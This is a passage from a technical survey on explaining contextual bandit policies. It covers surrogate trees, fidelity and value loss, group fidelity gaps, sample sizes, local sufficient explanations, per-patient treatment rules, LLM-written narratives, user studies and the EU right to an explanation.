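Thompson sampling gave participants the best outcomes during the experiment but led to a slightly worse tree than random assignment, probably because it stopped exploring some charities too early. Two variants designed to collect better data for learning a policy didn't beat random assignment either. TreeBagging earned somewhat less reward during the experiment but produced a better tree, and raising its minimum probability improved the tree further. In an experiment of this size, however, the choice of algorithm affected participants' outcomes far more than the quality of the final tree. The trees differed by only about 1%, while TreeBagging cut regret by 20% compared with random assignment.

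### Replacing the bandit without explaining it

A tree fitted to rewards can differ from the bandit's policy because it chooses better actions. Suppose the shop's log eventually shows that returning phone customers at the weekend buy slightly more often after seeing A. The search would then return "B for new customers, A for others", and the shop would benefit from adopting that rule. But if the bandit's linear model still scores B higher for those weekend customers, it will keep showing them B, so the rule would not explain the bandit's choice.

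In the charity experiment, the final tree could choose among only four charities, while the bandit kept showing all eight. The bandit's probabilities came from the votes of 50 trees, none of which was the tree the researchers later tested. The average probability that the bandit chose the tree's charity rose during the experiment, as one would expect when both learn from the same rewards, and this is a reason to trust the tree as a replacement. As with copied trees, though, only measuring fidelity directly would show how often the tree and the bandit agree.

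## Measuring how faithfully rules reproduce decisions

To find out whether a set of rules describes a bandit, an analyst runs both on the same contexts and counts how often they choose the same arm. For rules σ, a teacher policy π and contexts x_1 to x_n,

Fidelity = (1/n) Σ_i 1[σ(x_i) = π(x_i)].

The same score works for other kinds of policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), for example, uses the percentage of states in which a game-playing agent and its surrogate choose the same action. For a bandit, π should be the greedy policy, because no set of rules can match every arm logged during exploration.

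### Which contexts to average over

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) defines fidelity as an expectation over a distribution of inputs, so it changes when the distribution does. The shop's rule "B for new customers" differs from the bandit only for returning phone customers at the weekend, so its fidelity is 87.5% when all eight contexts are equally common. If those customers made up 2% of visits, fidelity would be 98%, and if a promotion raised their share to 30%, it would be 70%, with no change to the rule or the bandit.

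Fidelity on the training contexts usually overstates fidelity on future contexts, because the learner chose its splits to fit the training data. The best estimate of future fidelity comes from a later part of the log than the one used for fitting. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, split their data this way. They had the language model GPT-6 Astra write surrogate formulas for models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, using only queries to those models. On patients from later months, the formulas reproduced an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. However, the formulas had a median of 128 terms, so few clinicians could understand one quickly.

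Synthetic contexts can be unrealistic, as with TREPAN, but they suit a stricter aim, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts with fidelity on a finite sample: a surrogate that equals its teacher at every possible input. Finding the smallest tree that does this for an ensemble of trees is computationally hard. Checking a given tree against a linear bandit is easy. For each leaf, the analyst fixes the features on its path, sets every other feature to the value least favourable to the leaf's arm, and computes B's advantage:

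- n, which ends at B: at worst 0.10 − 0.09 = +0.01
- ¬n ∧ ¬m, which ends at A: at worst 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05
- ¬n ∧ m ∧ ¬w, which ends at A: 0.06 − 0.09 = −0.03
- ¬n ∧ m ∧ w, which ends at B: 0.06 + 0.04 − 0.09 = +0.01

The sign matches the assigned arm in every leaf, so the tree reproduces the policy's decisions exactly. With thirty yes-or-no features, this check takes one sum per leaf instead of about a billion queries to test every possible input.

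### Value loss

Fidelity counts every disagreement equally. Value loss weights each one by the reward the teacher expects to lose:

Value loss = (1/n) Σ_i [ f̂(x_i, π(x_i)) − f̂(x_i, σ(x_i)) ].

For a greedy teacher, this is the average of VIPER's loss ℓ. A context where the rules and the teacher agree adds nothing to the sum. A context where they disagree adds at most u, the largest gap between the best and worst estimates in any context. Therefore

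Value loss ≤ (1 − fidelity) · u.

In the shop, u is 0.11, so a rule with a fidelity of 87.5% loses at most 0.125 × 0.11 = 0.01375 purchases per visit. Two rules with that fidelity can still differ widely:

| Rule | Customers it gets wrong | Fidelity | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B if n | Returning, on a phone, at the weekend (gap 0.01) | 87.5% | 0.00125 |
| B if (n ∧ ¬m) ∨ (m ∧ w) | New, on a phone, on a weekday (gap 0.07) | 87.5% | 0.00875 |

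The second rule loses seven times as much as the first. Showing everyone B, the best single offer, would lose 0.02125 per visit compared with the bandit, so this is the benefit of personalisation. The first rule loses 6% of that benefit, and the second loses 41%.

A low value loss doesn't guarantee high fidelity, as the copied health policies showed, so both are worth reporting. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for extracting rules from policies with continuous actions, measures how close the rules are to the original policy and how much reward they earn relative to it.

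The bound depends on decisions not affecting later ones, as in a bandit, where one mistake can reduce the reward by at most u. Bastani and colleagues construct a sequential task in which one policy almost always matches its teacher's actions but earns nothing, while another departs from them in a fixed share of situations and earns nearly the full reward.

Errors in the reward model also affect value loss. Off-policy evaluation can instead use logged rewards to estimate the bandit's value minus the rules' value. This difference may be negative, meaning the rules do better than the bandit.

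### Arms and groups that an average hides

Suppose the shop adds a third offer, C, and the bandit shows it in 100 of 10,000 contexts. Rules that never mention C can still agree with the bandit in the other 9,900 and have a fidelity of 99%. Recall for each arm exposes the problem:

Recall(a) = share of the contexts where the teacher chooses a in which the rules also choose a.

Recall for C is zero. Fidelity is the average of the arms' recalls, weighted by how often the teacher chooses each arm, so an arm with a 1% share can lower fidelity by at most one percentage point. Precision for C, the fraction of contexts given C by the rules where the teacher also chooses C, is worth reporting too.

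Groups of customers need the same treatment. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, use two measures. One is the largest shortfall of any group from the overall fidelity:

Maximum gap = max_j [ fidelity − fidelity in group j ].

The second measure is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups. In tests of four explanation methods on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, with groups defined by sex or race, fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups. For disadvantaged groups, it was up to 21% below the average. Rebalancing the groups during training reduced the gaps in some cases but did not remove them. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses the same two measures.

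Unequal fidelity can mislead someone who uses the rules to check whether a bandit treats groups alike. In the shop, the two rules from the previous table give opposite impressions:

| Policy | New customers shown B | Returning customers shown B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 100% | 25% | 75 points |
| B if n | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| B if (n ∧ ¬m) ∨ (m ∧ w) | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

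One rule overstates the difference between the groups by 25 points, and the other understates it by 25. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion always equals the difference between the groups' average errors, where an error is positive if the rule shows B too often and negative if it shows B too seldom.

An analyst can also search for groups where the rules fit poorly without specifying those groups in advance. Liu and Yang planted a flaw in eight copies of their models by lowering the predicted risk for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients. Their script searched clauses of one to three conditions for groups in which a model departed from a simple additive description, and it found all eight flaws. GPT-6 Astra, which had no such procedure, found the flaws in all 24 runs. An analyst could use the same kind of search to find the clauses where the rules and the bandit disagree most.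 The resulting groups should be checked on fresh contexts, because a search through thousands of clauses will turn up some that look bad by chance.

### Contexts with no rule or with conflicting rules

The fidelity formula assumes that σ(x) is always a single arm. A list of unordered rules may not provide one. Take these three:

- B if n
- B if m ∧ w
- A if ¬m

Returning phone customers on weekdays match no rule. New desktop customers match the first and third rules, which give different offers, on both weekdays and weekends. New phone customers at the weekend match the first two rules, but both give B, so there is no conflict. In the five contexts where the rules give a single offer, it is always the one the bandit chooses. The rules' fidelity is therefore 100% if the analyst ignores the other three contexts and 62.5% if the analyst counts them as failures.

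With "otherwise A" added and the first matching rule applied, this list reproduces the policy's decisions exactly. If "A if ¬m" comes first instead, new desktop customers get the wrong offer and fidelity falls to 75%. The default and the order are part of the rules, so the analyst should set them before measuring fidelity. The Iris formulas from the Tsetlin machine bandit would have failed a check for conflicts.

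Lakkaraju and Bastani measure cover, the number of cases that satisfy at least one rule, and rule overlap, the number of extra rules that apply to the same case. *RCProb* (2026), a method for extracting rules from ensembles of trees, also reports how many rules match a case but are never the first to match. These rules don't affect any decision, but a reader may mistake them for part of the policy. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) describes a rule surrogate that triggers an update of its rules when none of them applies to a case.

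### How many contexts to check

Suppose the rules and the bandit agree in all 300 fresh contexts. The true disagreement rate p may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent contexts is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 contexts, the limit is about 1%, so the value loss in the shop is below 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.0011, or about one purchase in 900 visits. Drug-safety specialists call this shortcut the rule of three and use it when a side effect has not appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups.

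For a subgroup, n counts only the contexts in that subgroup. If the bandit shows offer C 1% of the time, a sample of 300 contexts includes about three with C. Even if the rules match the bandit on all three, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is still 63%. The analyst can instead run the bandit on a long log and keep 300 contexts in which it chooses C. That takes about 30,000 logged contexts but no new customers.

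When there are some disagreements, an ordinary confidence interval works. With 12 disagreements in 300 cases, the estimated rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%.

These limits hold only if the contexts are independent. Liu and Yang's language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but the three runs on each model always had the same outcome, so they treated the result as 24 observations, which gave an interval of 80% to 99%. Similarly, if 300 visits come from 100 customers with three identical visits each, the limit after perfect agreement is 3% instead of 1%. An analyst who uses contexts to choose the size of the tree also needs new ones to measure its fidelity.

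### The same decisions for different reasons

Rules can match every decision and still name the wrong features. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value. The model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. The explanation has perfect fidelity but never mentions the feature the model uses.

The study also tested this with a model that used race and gender, built from data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail. Three sets of rules were written to explain the model. The set that mentioned race and gender had a fidelity of 98.9%. A second set, which left them out and mentioned previous jail terms and missed court dates, had 98.2%, and a third with none of these features had 97.3%. Each of 41 law students saw either the model or one of the explanations. Only 9% of those who saw the model would have trusted it enough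 to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the rules with jail terms and court dates. The groups had only about ten people each, but the difference is very large.

Querying the bandit on altered contexts can distinguish between such explanations. Suppose the shop also records s, whether the customer has a small screen, and in the log s always equals m. The rules n ∨ (m ∧ w) and n ∨ (s ∧ w) then have the same fidelity on every logged context. The analyst takes a returning phone customer at the weekend, sets s to 0 and leaves m at 1. If the bandit still chooses B, that choice doesn't require s = 1 here. If it switches to A, the first rule is wrong.

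Both rules may be wrong. A linear model can divide the phone effect of 0.06 equally between m and s, because the two features always match in the log. B's advantage for this customer is then 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.04 − 0.09 = +0.01, and setting either m or s to 0 lowers it to −0.02. The rule that holds for all sixteen combinations is n ∨ (m ∧ s ∧ w). Testing on real customers would not reveal this, but it will matter when the shop gets its first visitors with tablets, for whom m and s differ.

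*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes a general version of this test, in which the analyst changes a case so that it breaks a rule's condition and checks whether the model's output changes. When rules overlap, the test can make a correct clause look wrong. For example, a new phone customer at the weekend satisfies m ∧ w, but setting m to 0 doesn't change the offer, because being new is enough by itself. The analyst should therefore test each clause on contexts that satisfy no other clause for the same arm.

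### Rules that change with the sample

Even with a frozen bandit as the teacher, two samples of contexts can produce different trees. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, point out that the reader may then learn more about the sample than about the teacher. They accept a structure that is partly due to chance if the tree will replace the teacher, because the tree then makes the decisions, but if the tree is supposed to explain the teacher, another analyst should be able to get the same tree.

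An analyst can generate as many contexts as needed and have the teacher label them, so the question is how many are enough. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, compare the best candidate with each rival. Let d be the difference in their average loss, and s² the variance of that difference from one context to the next. To keep the chance that a second sample reverses the ranking below 5%, the sample size must satisfy

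n > 2 · 1.645² · s² / d².

Suppose two trees have fidelities of 95% and 94.5% and are never wrong on the same context. Then d is 0.005, s² is about 0.105, and the formula requires about 23,000 contexts. The shop's two rules with a fidelity of 87.5% have d = 0, so no sample could separate them reliably by fidelity. Comparing them by value loss takes only about 55 contexts. With several rivals, the procedure adds up their chances of winning and enlarges the sample until the total is small enough. It also caps the sample size, because near-ties would otherwise keep it running almost indefinitely.

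To measure stability directly, an analyst can extract rules from several samples and compare the results. Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *MOSS*, use the share of rules that two sets R₁ and R₂ have in common:

Similarity = 2 · |R₁ ∩ R₂| / ( |R₁| + |R₂| ).

On a dataset about galaxies, three methods each produced nine rules from each of five splits of the data. RuleFit, which selects rules for accuracy, kept no rule across all five splits and had an R² of 0.85. SIRUS, which selects for stability, kept two and had an R² of 0.74. MOSS, which selects for both, kept four and had an R² of 0.83. These rules predict outcomes rather than a teacher's choices, but the results suggest that rules can be made more stable with little loss of accuracy.

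Comparing the text of rules can overstate the instability. The sets {n, m ∧ w} and {n, ¬n ∧ m ∧ w} make identical decisions but have a similarity of 0.5. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) reports many such cases on a credit dataset, where 5,497 different trees scored close to the best possible but produced only 347 distinct sets of predictions. An analyst should therefore compare the decisions as well as the rules.

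Longer rules are harder to recover consistently. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an automated agent examined models with a known decision tree planted in them and described the rule in words. For a tree with one level, it found the correct rule in all five runs. For a tree with three levels, it reported a structurally different rule on almost every run, with accuracy between 47% and 87%. The model was the same in each run, so the variation came from the extraction.

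### "Faithful to What?"

A perfectly faithful copy of a bad policy is also bad. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examines the relation between fidelity and accuracy in regression, where models predict numbers. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a neural network, a linear surrogate that imitates the network, and a linear baseline that learns from the data directly. The fidelity measure, called the linearity score, is the R² between the network f and the surrogate g:

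λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

| Dataset | Fidelity λ | Network's R² | Surrogate's R² | Baseline's R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve, x · sin(x) | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The synthetic curve is a sanity check, since no straight line fits it. The insurance result is more surprising because the surrogate copies the network closely but predicts costs worse than a plain linear model. If the network's errors and the surrogate's departures from the network were unrelated, the surrogate's R² would be about 0.8. It is 0.67, so the two kinds of error must have added to each other. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures.

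The third dataset covers house prices in California. The network learned from the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity was about 0.65 there and in the top 10%, but only 0.29 in the bottom 10%. Although fidelity was about the same in the middle and at the top, the surrogate had larger errors than the network in the middle and smaller ones at the top, where the network did badly.

The warning also applies to policies, but the numbers don't carry over, because a bandit's choice depends only on which arm has the highest estimate. In the shop, a linear surrogate of B's advantage that leaves out the weekend has an R² of 0.89, and one that uses only n has an R² of 0.66, yet both lead to the same rule, "B if n". Fidelity to the teacher's choices also limits how much reward the rules can lose. If rewards are 0 or 1, rules that match the teacher 99% of the time earn at most 0.01 less per decision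 on average, even if all of the teacher's estimates are wrong. But a policy's advantage over the best single arm is often small, and rules with high fidelity can lose much of it, as the shop's second rule does. The closest equivalent of Eshbaugh's baseline is a policy tree fitted directly to logged rewards.

A faithful description of a model can still be wrong about the world, so rules that accurately describe a bandit can be wrong about customers. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in Liu and Yang's unaltered models, but only 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features.

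### A four-part test

A stricter standard comes from Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*. These models are large pretrained networks that read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. The researchers proposed a simple rule for each model. For TabPFNv2, the rule is a weighted vote among the labelled rows; for TabICLv2, it is to choose the class whose average example is nearest. They call a rule faithful if it passes four tests:

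1. Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. Its choices agree with the model's well beyond chance, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8.
4. It still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names.

Cohen's kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the rules and the bandit chose independently at their usual rates. If a bandit chooses A 99% of the time, rules that always choose A have a fidelity of 99% but a kappa of zero. The shop's two rules with 87.5% fidelity both have a kappa of 0.75, so they would fail.

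The vote passed on 40 of 49 datasets and the nearest-average rule on 43. Moderate changes to the first two thresholds moved these counts by only a few datasets. The vote had trouble with many classes, and its correlation with the model fell to between 0.71 and 0.76 on ten-class problems. Averaged over all 49 datasets, its accuracy was 5.0 points below the model's, outside the three-point limit. Biloš and colleagues say a similar rule for a third model, Mitra, falls short of the standard with a gap of 4.5 points, so they don't seem to apply the limit consistently.

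The results also show why one score is not enough. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 appear to work differently, yet they chose the same label 93% of the time, more often than either model agreed with its own rule (87% for the vote and 92% for the nearest average). The nearest-average rule almost matched its model's accuracy, but its probabilities were far less reliable, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy rising from 0.04 to 0.46. If a bandit's exploration depends on its estimates, such a rule might reproduce the greedy arm but misstate how often customers see the other arms.

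The fourth test is the hardest to carry out. In TabPFNv2, disabling the attention pattern that supplies the votes reduced accuracy from 87% to 49%. This shows that the model depends on the pattern, but not that the pattern is sufficient.

A bandit's features allow a simpler version, in which the analyst leaves the features in the rules unchanged, shuffles the values of all the others between contexts, and measures fidelity again. Suppose the bandit uses m, while the rule n ∨ (s ∧ w) uses s. Fidelity is 100% in the log because s always matches m there. After m is shuffled, the rule and the bandit disagree whenever a returning customer visits at the weekend and m differs from s. If each feature is 1 half the time, this happens in one context in eight, and fidelity falls to 87.5%.

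## Rules for a single decision and how people use them

A customer who asks why she saw offer B needs only a reason that applies to her. Such a reason is called a local explanation, or a local rule if it is a condition on features. It can be short even when the shop's full policy is long, because it only has to hold for cases like hers.

### Conditions that settle the decision

Take a new customer on a phone at the weekend. Three literals describe her: n, m and w. A set of her literals is sufficient if every context that shares them gets the same arm, whatever the other features are. In symbols, a set of features S is sufficient for a case x under a policy π if

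π(z) = π(x) for every context z with z_i = x_i for all i in S.

The set is minimal if dropping any one of its literals breaks the guarantee. Logicians call a minimal sufficient condition a prime implicant, and explainability researchers call it a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation.

An analyst can test a set with the same worst-case check that verified the leaves of the shop's tree. B leads by at least 0.01 for every new customer and for every phone customer at the weekend. Fixing m alone isn't enough, because a returning customer on a weekday gets A, and fixing w alone isn't enough either. So {n} and {m, w} are both minimal sufficient conditions. "You are new" and "you are on a phone at the weekend" both correctly explain the same decision, and the first is shorter but no more accurate.

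A simple procedure finds one such condition by starting with all the literals, trying to drop each in turn, and leaving it out if the arm stays fixed. With a linear bandit and two arms, checking the worst case takes one sum per attempt, so thirty features take thirty sums. The worst case is much harder to find for a neural network. The result also depends on the order of the attempts. Trying to drop n first leads to {m, w}, while trying m or w first leads to {n}, so whoever sets the order also determines which explanation the customer gets.

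Listing every minimal explanation avoids this choice, but the list can be long. If a policy offers B to anyone who meets at least five of ten conditions, a customer who meets all ten has 252 minimal explanations. A tree doesn't show these alternatives because it gives each customer only one path, which for the customer above is n.

### Sampled rules and counterfactuals

Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, estimates sufficiency by sampling. It varies the features outside a candidate rule, runs the model on the altered cases, and measures how often the decision stays the same, which is the rule's precision. The rule's coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that very probably exceed a chosen precision, such as 95%. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for neural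 networks.

With all eight of the shop's contexts equally likely, the candidate rules for this customer compare as follows:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage | Guarantees B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 100% | 50% | Yes |
| m ∧ w | 100% | 25% | Yes |
| m | 75% | 50% | No |
| w | 75% | 50% | No |

The precision changes with the sample. Suppose 90% of the sampled phone visits come from new customers and half take place at the weekend. Only returning phone customers on weekdays get A, and they make up 5% of these visits, so "on a phone" now has a precision of 95% and could qualify as an anchor. A returning customer using a phone on a Tuesday would expect B from that rule but see A. An anchor therefore describes what usually happens among the sampled cases and, unlike a sufficient condition, can have exceptions.

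A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different arm. "Had you not been new, you would have seen A" is correct for a new customer at a desktop on a weekday. It is false for the new customer on a phone at the weekend, because m ∧ w still gives her B. Switching her to A requires a change that makes both of her sufficient conditions false, as in "had you been a returning customer at a desktop".

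This matters to people who want a different result. A returning customer at a desktop on a weekday sees A, and {¬n, ¬m} is a correct minimal explanation. If he takes it as advice and switches to a phone, he still sees A, because {¬n, ¬w} is also sufficient. A counterfactual would have shown him that he needs to use a phone on a weekend.

### A separate rule for each patient

Medicine has a similar problem when a neural network recommends treatments. Khadem Charvadeh, Panageas and Chen (2026), in *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models*, propose a method called LI-ITR that builds a simple rule around each patient. It has four steps:

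1. Train a neural network to predict the outcome from a patient's features and treatment.
2. Generate synthetic neighbours, which are invented patients similar to the real one. A second network, called a variational autoencoder, compresses the features into a few hidden variables, adds noise to them and converts them back. Each neighbour gets a treatment by coin toss.
3. Ask the first network to predict every neighbour's outcome.
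4. Fit several linear models, called experts, to these predictions. A gating network assigns each neighbour to one expert, and the expert it selects for the real patient supplies the rule.

Each expert k predicts the outcome as

μ_k = β_k1 · H₀ + (β_k2 · H₁) T,

where T is 1 for one treatment and 0 for the other, H₀ contains features that affect the outcome under either treatment, and H₁ contains features that change the treatment's effect. If higher outcomes are better, the rule is to choose T = 1 when β_k2 · H₁ is positive.

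The method is a response to weaknesses in LIME, a popular technique that fits one weighted linear model around a case. Like TREPAN, LIME changes each feature separately, so it can generate implausible cases. A single linear model also fails when the neighbourhood includes patients who respond in opposite ways.

In simulations with 1,000 test cases, LI-ITR chose the better treatment more than 99% of the time, almost exactly as often as the neural network. LIME did so about 88% of the time, and two standard methods for learning one global rule about 83%. The task suited LI-ITR because the true treatment effect was linear within each of four regions. But when Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues added a quadratic term that the experts couldn't represent, accuracy stayed above 98%.

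They then applied the method to 1,819 women with breast cancer who had started hormone therapy. About a quarter took tamoxifen and the rest took an aromatase inhibitor. They aimed to limit increases in AST, an enzyme that signals liver damage. In 454 test patients, LI-ITR recommended tamoxifen for 94%. The estimated average change in AST under its recommendations was −2.92 units, compared with −2.80 for the neural network and −2.73 for a method that gave everyone tamoxifen.

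These differences are too small to show that the local rules are better than the network. The estimates use inverse-propensity weighting, and at the average propensity for tamoxifen, a single patient whose AST changed by 14 units would shift an estimate by about 0.13. The evidence that the rules resemble the network is stronger, since their predictions differed from the network's by 0.17 units on average, compared with 0.54 for LIME. However, this measures agreement on predicted AST, and a small error can reverse the recommendation when the predictions for the two treatments are nearly equal.

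The rules also differ greatly between patients. For one woman, tamoxifen had a large coefficient and the strongest interactions were with laboratory values. For another, race and marital status had larger coefficients, and the effect of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, had the opposite sign. A doctor can examine each rule, but 454 separate lists of coefficients are no easier to audit as a policy than the network. None of the lists is a sufficient condition, because none specifies how far the patient's features could change before the recommendation changed.

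### Language models as narrators

*Scalable and Interpretable Contextual Bandits* takes a different approach in a prototype for retail coupons. For each shopper and product category, a logistic regression predicts whether the shopper will "clip" an offer, meaning save the coupon. Its features include brand loyalty, season, the size of the discount, and the time since the last purchase relative to the shopper's usual cycle. After each response y, which is 1 for a clip and 0 otherwise, the weights change by

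w ← w + η (y − σ(w · x)) x,

where σ(w · x) is the predicted probability and η sets the size of the step. The system stores every version of the weights, and when they change significantly, a language model describes the history in words. The sample text portrays a "brand-loyal, non-seasonal member" who clips offers when it is time to restock and cares only moderately about discounts.

A marketer could read this easily, but several steps separate it from any particular decision. The system combines category predictions into a score for each offer, then replaces the predicted probability p with a random draw from a Beta distribution with parameters κp and κ(1 − p). If two offers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, the weaker one gets the higher draw about 39% of the time when κ is 10, and less than 1% of the time when κ is 1,000. A description of the weights can't show which offer got the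 higher draw in a given decision.

The text can also emphasise the wrong feature. It lists the time since the last purchase as the main influence on this shopper, but that feature has the same value for every offer in a category, so it raises or lowers all their scores together. It may explain why the shopper clips coupons this week, but not why one coffee coupon ranked above another.

The design does not include a test of whether the text matches the bandit's choices. One way to measure this fidelity would be to give readers the description and two offers, ask which offer the bandit would rank first without the random draw, and count how often they are right. The researchers acknowledge that they have not formally evaluated how people perceive the output, and they have not compared the bandit's performance with LinUCB or Thompson sampling.

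A narrower task for the language model makes its text easier to check. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) prompts the model to trace one case through a decision tree that imitates a game-playing agent and to mark each comparison as true or false. Anyone with the tree can verify these steps. The model must then give a reason in terms of the game, but the tree doesn't contain that information. In the published example for Ms. Pac-Man, the features are unnamed outputs of a neural network, so the explanation only repeats that feature 13 was above its threshold and two others were below theirs. The paper also prints only three levels of each tree but reports fidelity and reward for the full trees, so a correct trace may still describe a different tree from the one evaluated.

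### What people understood

There is little evidence on how people use such explanations, and much of it concerns what they like. Wu and colleagues interviewed six software engineers, data scientists, project managers and marketers at Meta. All six preferred small trees and charts of segments to raw text, although the data scientists were more comfortable with text than the others were. All expected the explanations to improve their understanding and increase their confidence in the models. But they were potential users commenting on a product in development, and the interviews did not test whether anyone could predict a model's decision.

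Maher and colleagues did ask such questions about their bandit dashboard. Its main measure, "value gain", is the reward the bandit would lose without one of its parts:

g(part) = V(bandit) − V(bandit without the part).

The part can be an arm, a feature or everything except the default offer. The second value comes from off-policy evaluation. In the example, a mobile game sells items at several prices, and the $0.99 offer has a value gain of 17 cents per user.

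Each of the three interviews lasted 45 minutes and began with a short introduction to bandits. The marketing professionals all had extensive experience with A/B tests but little with bandits. They agreed on the two best offers and could identify weak ones. Two used a chart of value gain by feature to argue for removing features that contributed little, while the third ignored it and relied on experience of how users behave in different countries. They had the most trouble with the column showing each arm's value gain. All three first thought it compared the arm with the default offer, then realised this couldn't be right because the default offer had a value too. All three also asked whether the results were statistically significant, which the dashboard did not show.

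Value gain is an average, so it can't explain a single decision. In the shop, a bandit without access to m (whether the customer is on a phone) would offer B only to new customers and get 0.00125 fewer purchases per visit on average. That loss is small, but a returning customer at the weekend sees B only because she is on a phone.

Two studies tested whether people can follow a rule. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning were given a decision tree and worked out which action it would choose in situations from Ms. Pac-Man. After four trials, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Accuracy and response time were also recorded. The researchers conclude that the method improves human understanding, but the study as described can't show an improvement because it has no group that worked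 without the tree or with another kind of explanation. It also doesn't test whether people can predict the original agent.

Qian and colleagues report a similar study with 50 participants and present the answers, times and trust ratings as charts. The study's four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, which are the features in the earlier paper's tree. The tree printed in the new paper begins with a test of feature 13, so nobody could have answered the questions with it. With the earlier tree, the second question takes three comparisons (6,893 is below 14,173, 765 is below 2,305, and 6,188 is below 6,695), which lead to action 7. Such a question tests careful reading, and a participant could answer it correctly without learning anything about the game.

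Controlled experiments give better evidence about the length and form of rules. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked people to use rules to predict an output, verify a suggested one, and judge whether a change in the input would alter the output. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did. An analyst who shortens a rule by inventing a term such as "high-value visitor" may therefore make it harder to use. In the Anchors paper's experiment, people who saw rules predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations.

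Trust is a poor substitute for such tests, as the law students' reactions to Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading rules showed.

### What EU law requires

In some cases people have a legal right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and told her that certain data about her had "equal weighting".

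The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It concerns decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it probably doesn't cover a shop's choice between two offers. A bandit that decided who gets a loan could fall under it. The main requirements are:

- The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.
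- It must be concise and easy to understand. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data were used and how. The judgment also suggests that a national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is a counterfactual explanation.

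The words "actually applied" set a demanding standard for surrogates, although the Court did not discuss them. If a surrogate and the bandit disagree about an applicant, the surrogate's rule can't explain that applicant's result, even if its overall fidelity is 99%. Even when they agree, the rule may not meet the standard, since a surrogate can reach the same decision through a feature the bandit never used. The Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference between the assessment that led to the refusal and the result it had given the woman. A company whose surrogate contradicted its bandit might have to give a similar explanation.

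A surrogate could still help find a good explanation. The company could take a short condition from the surrogate, then query the bandit to check that the condition determines the decision and that the suggested changes would reverse it. The check has to use the version of the bandit that made the decision. If the bandit chose the arm at random to explore, an accurate explanation would also have to include the random choice.

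## Exploration and continued learning

A live bandit explores and keeps updating its estimates. Exploration limits how often any fixed rule can match the logged arms, and the updates can make a correct rule out of date.

### The agreement ceiling

Suppose a bandit chooses arm a in context x with probability p(a | x), while a rule σ always gives the same arm in the same context. The expected share of logged choices that the rule matches is

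Agreement = E[ p(σ(x) | x) ] ≤ E[ max_a p(a | x) ],

where E is the average over contexts. The limit on the right is the average probability of the likeliest arm. No deterministic rule can be expected to exceed it on new decisions, however long the rule is.

Under epsilon-greedy with two arms and ε = 0.1, the likeliest arm always has a probability of 95%, so the shop's exact greedy rule, n ∨ (m ∧ w), matches 95% of logged choices. The rule "B if n" matches 95% in seven contexts and 5% in the eighth, which averages 83.75%. An analyst who knows ε and the number of arms K can recover the fidelity to the greedy policy:

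Fidelity = (agreement − ε/K) / (1 − ε).

For "B if n" this gives (0.8375 − 0.05)/0.9 = 87.5%, the same as before. Without the correction, the analyst might keep adding clauses to a rule that is already perfect, and these clauses would only fit random choices.

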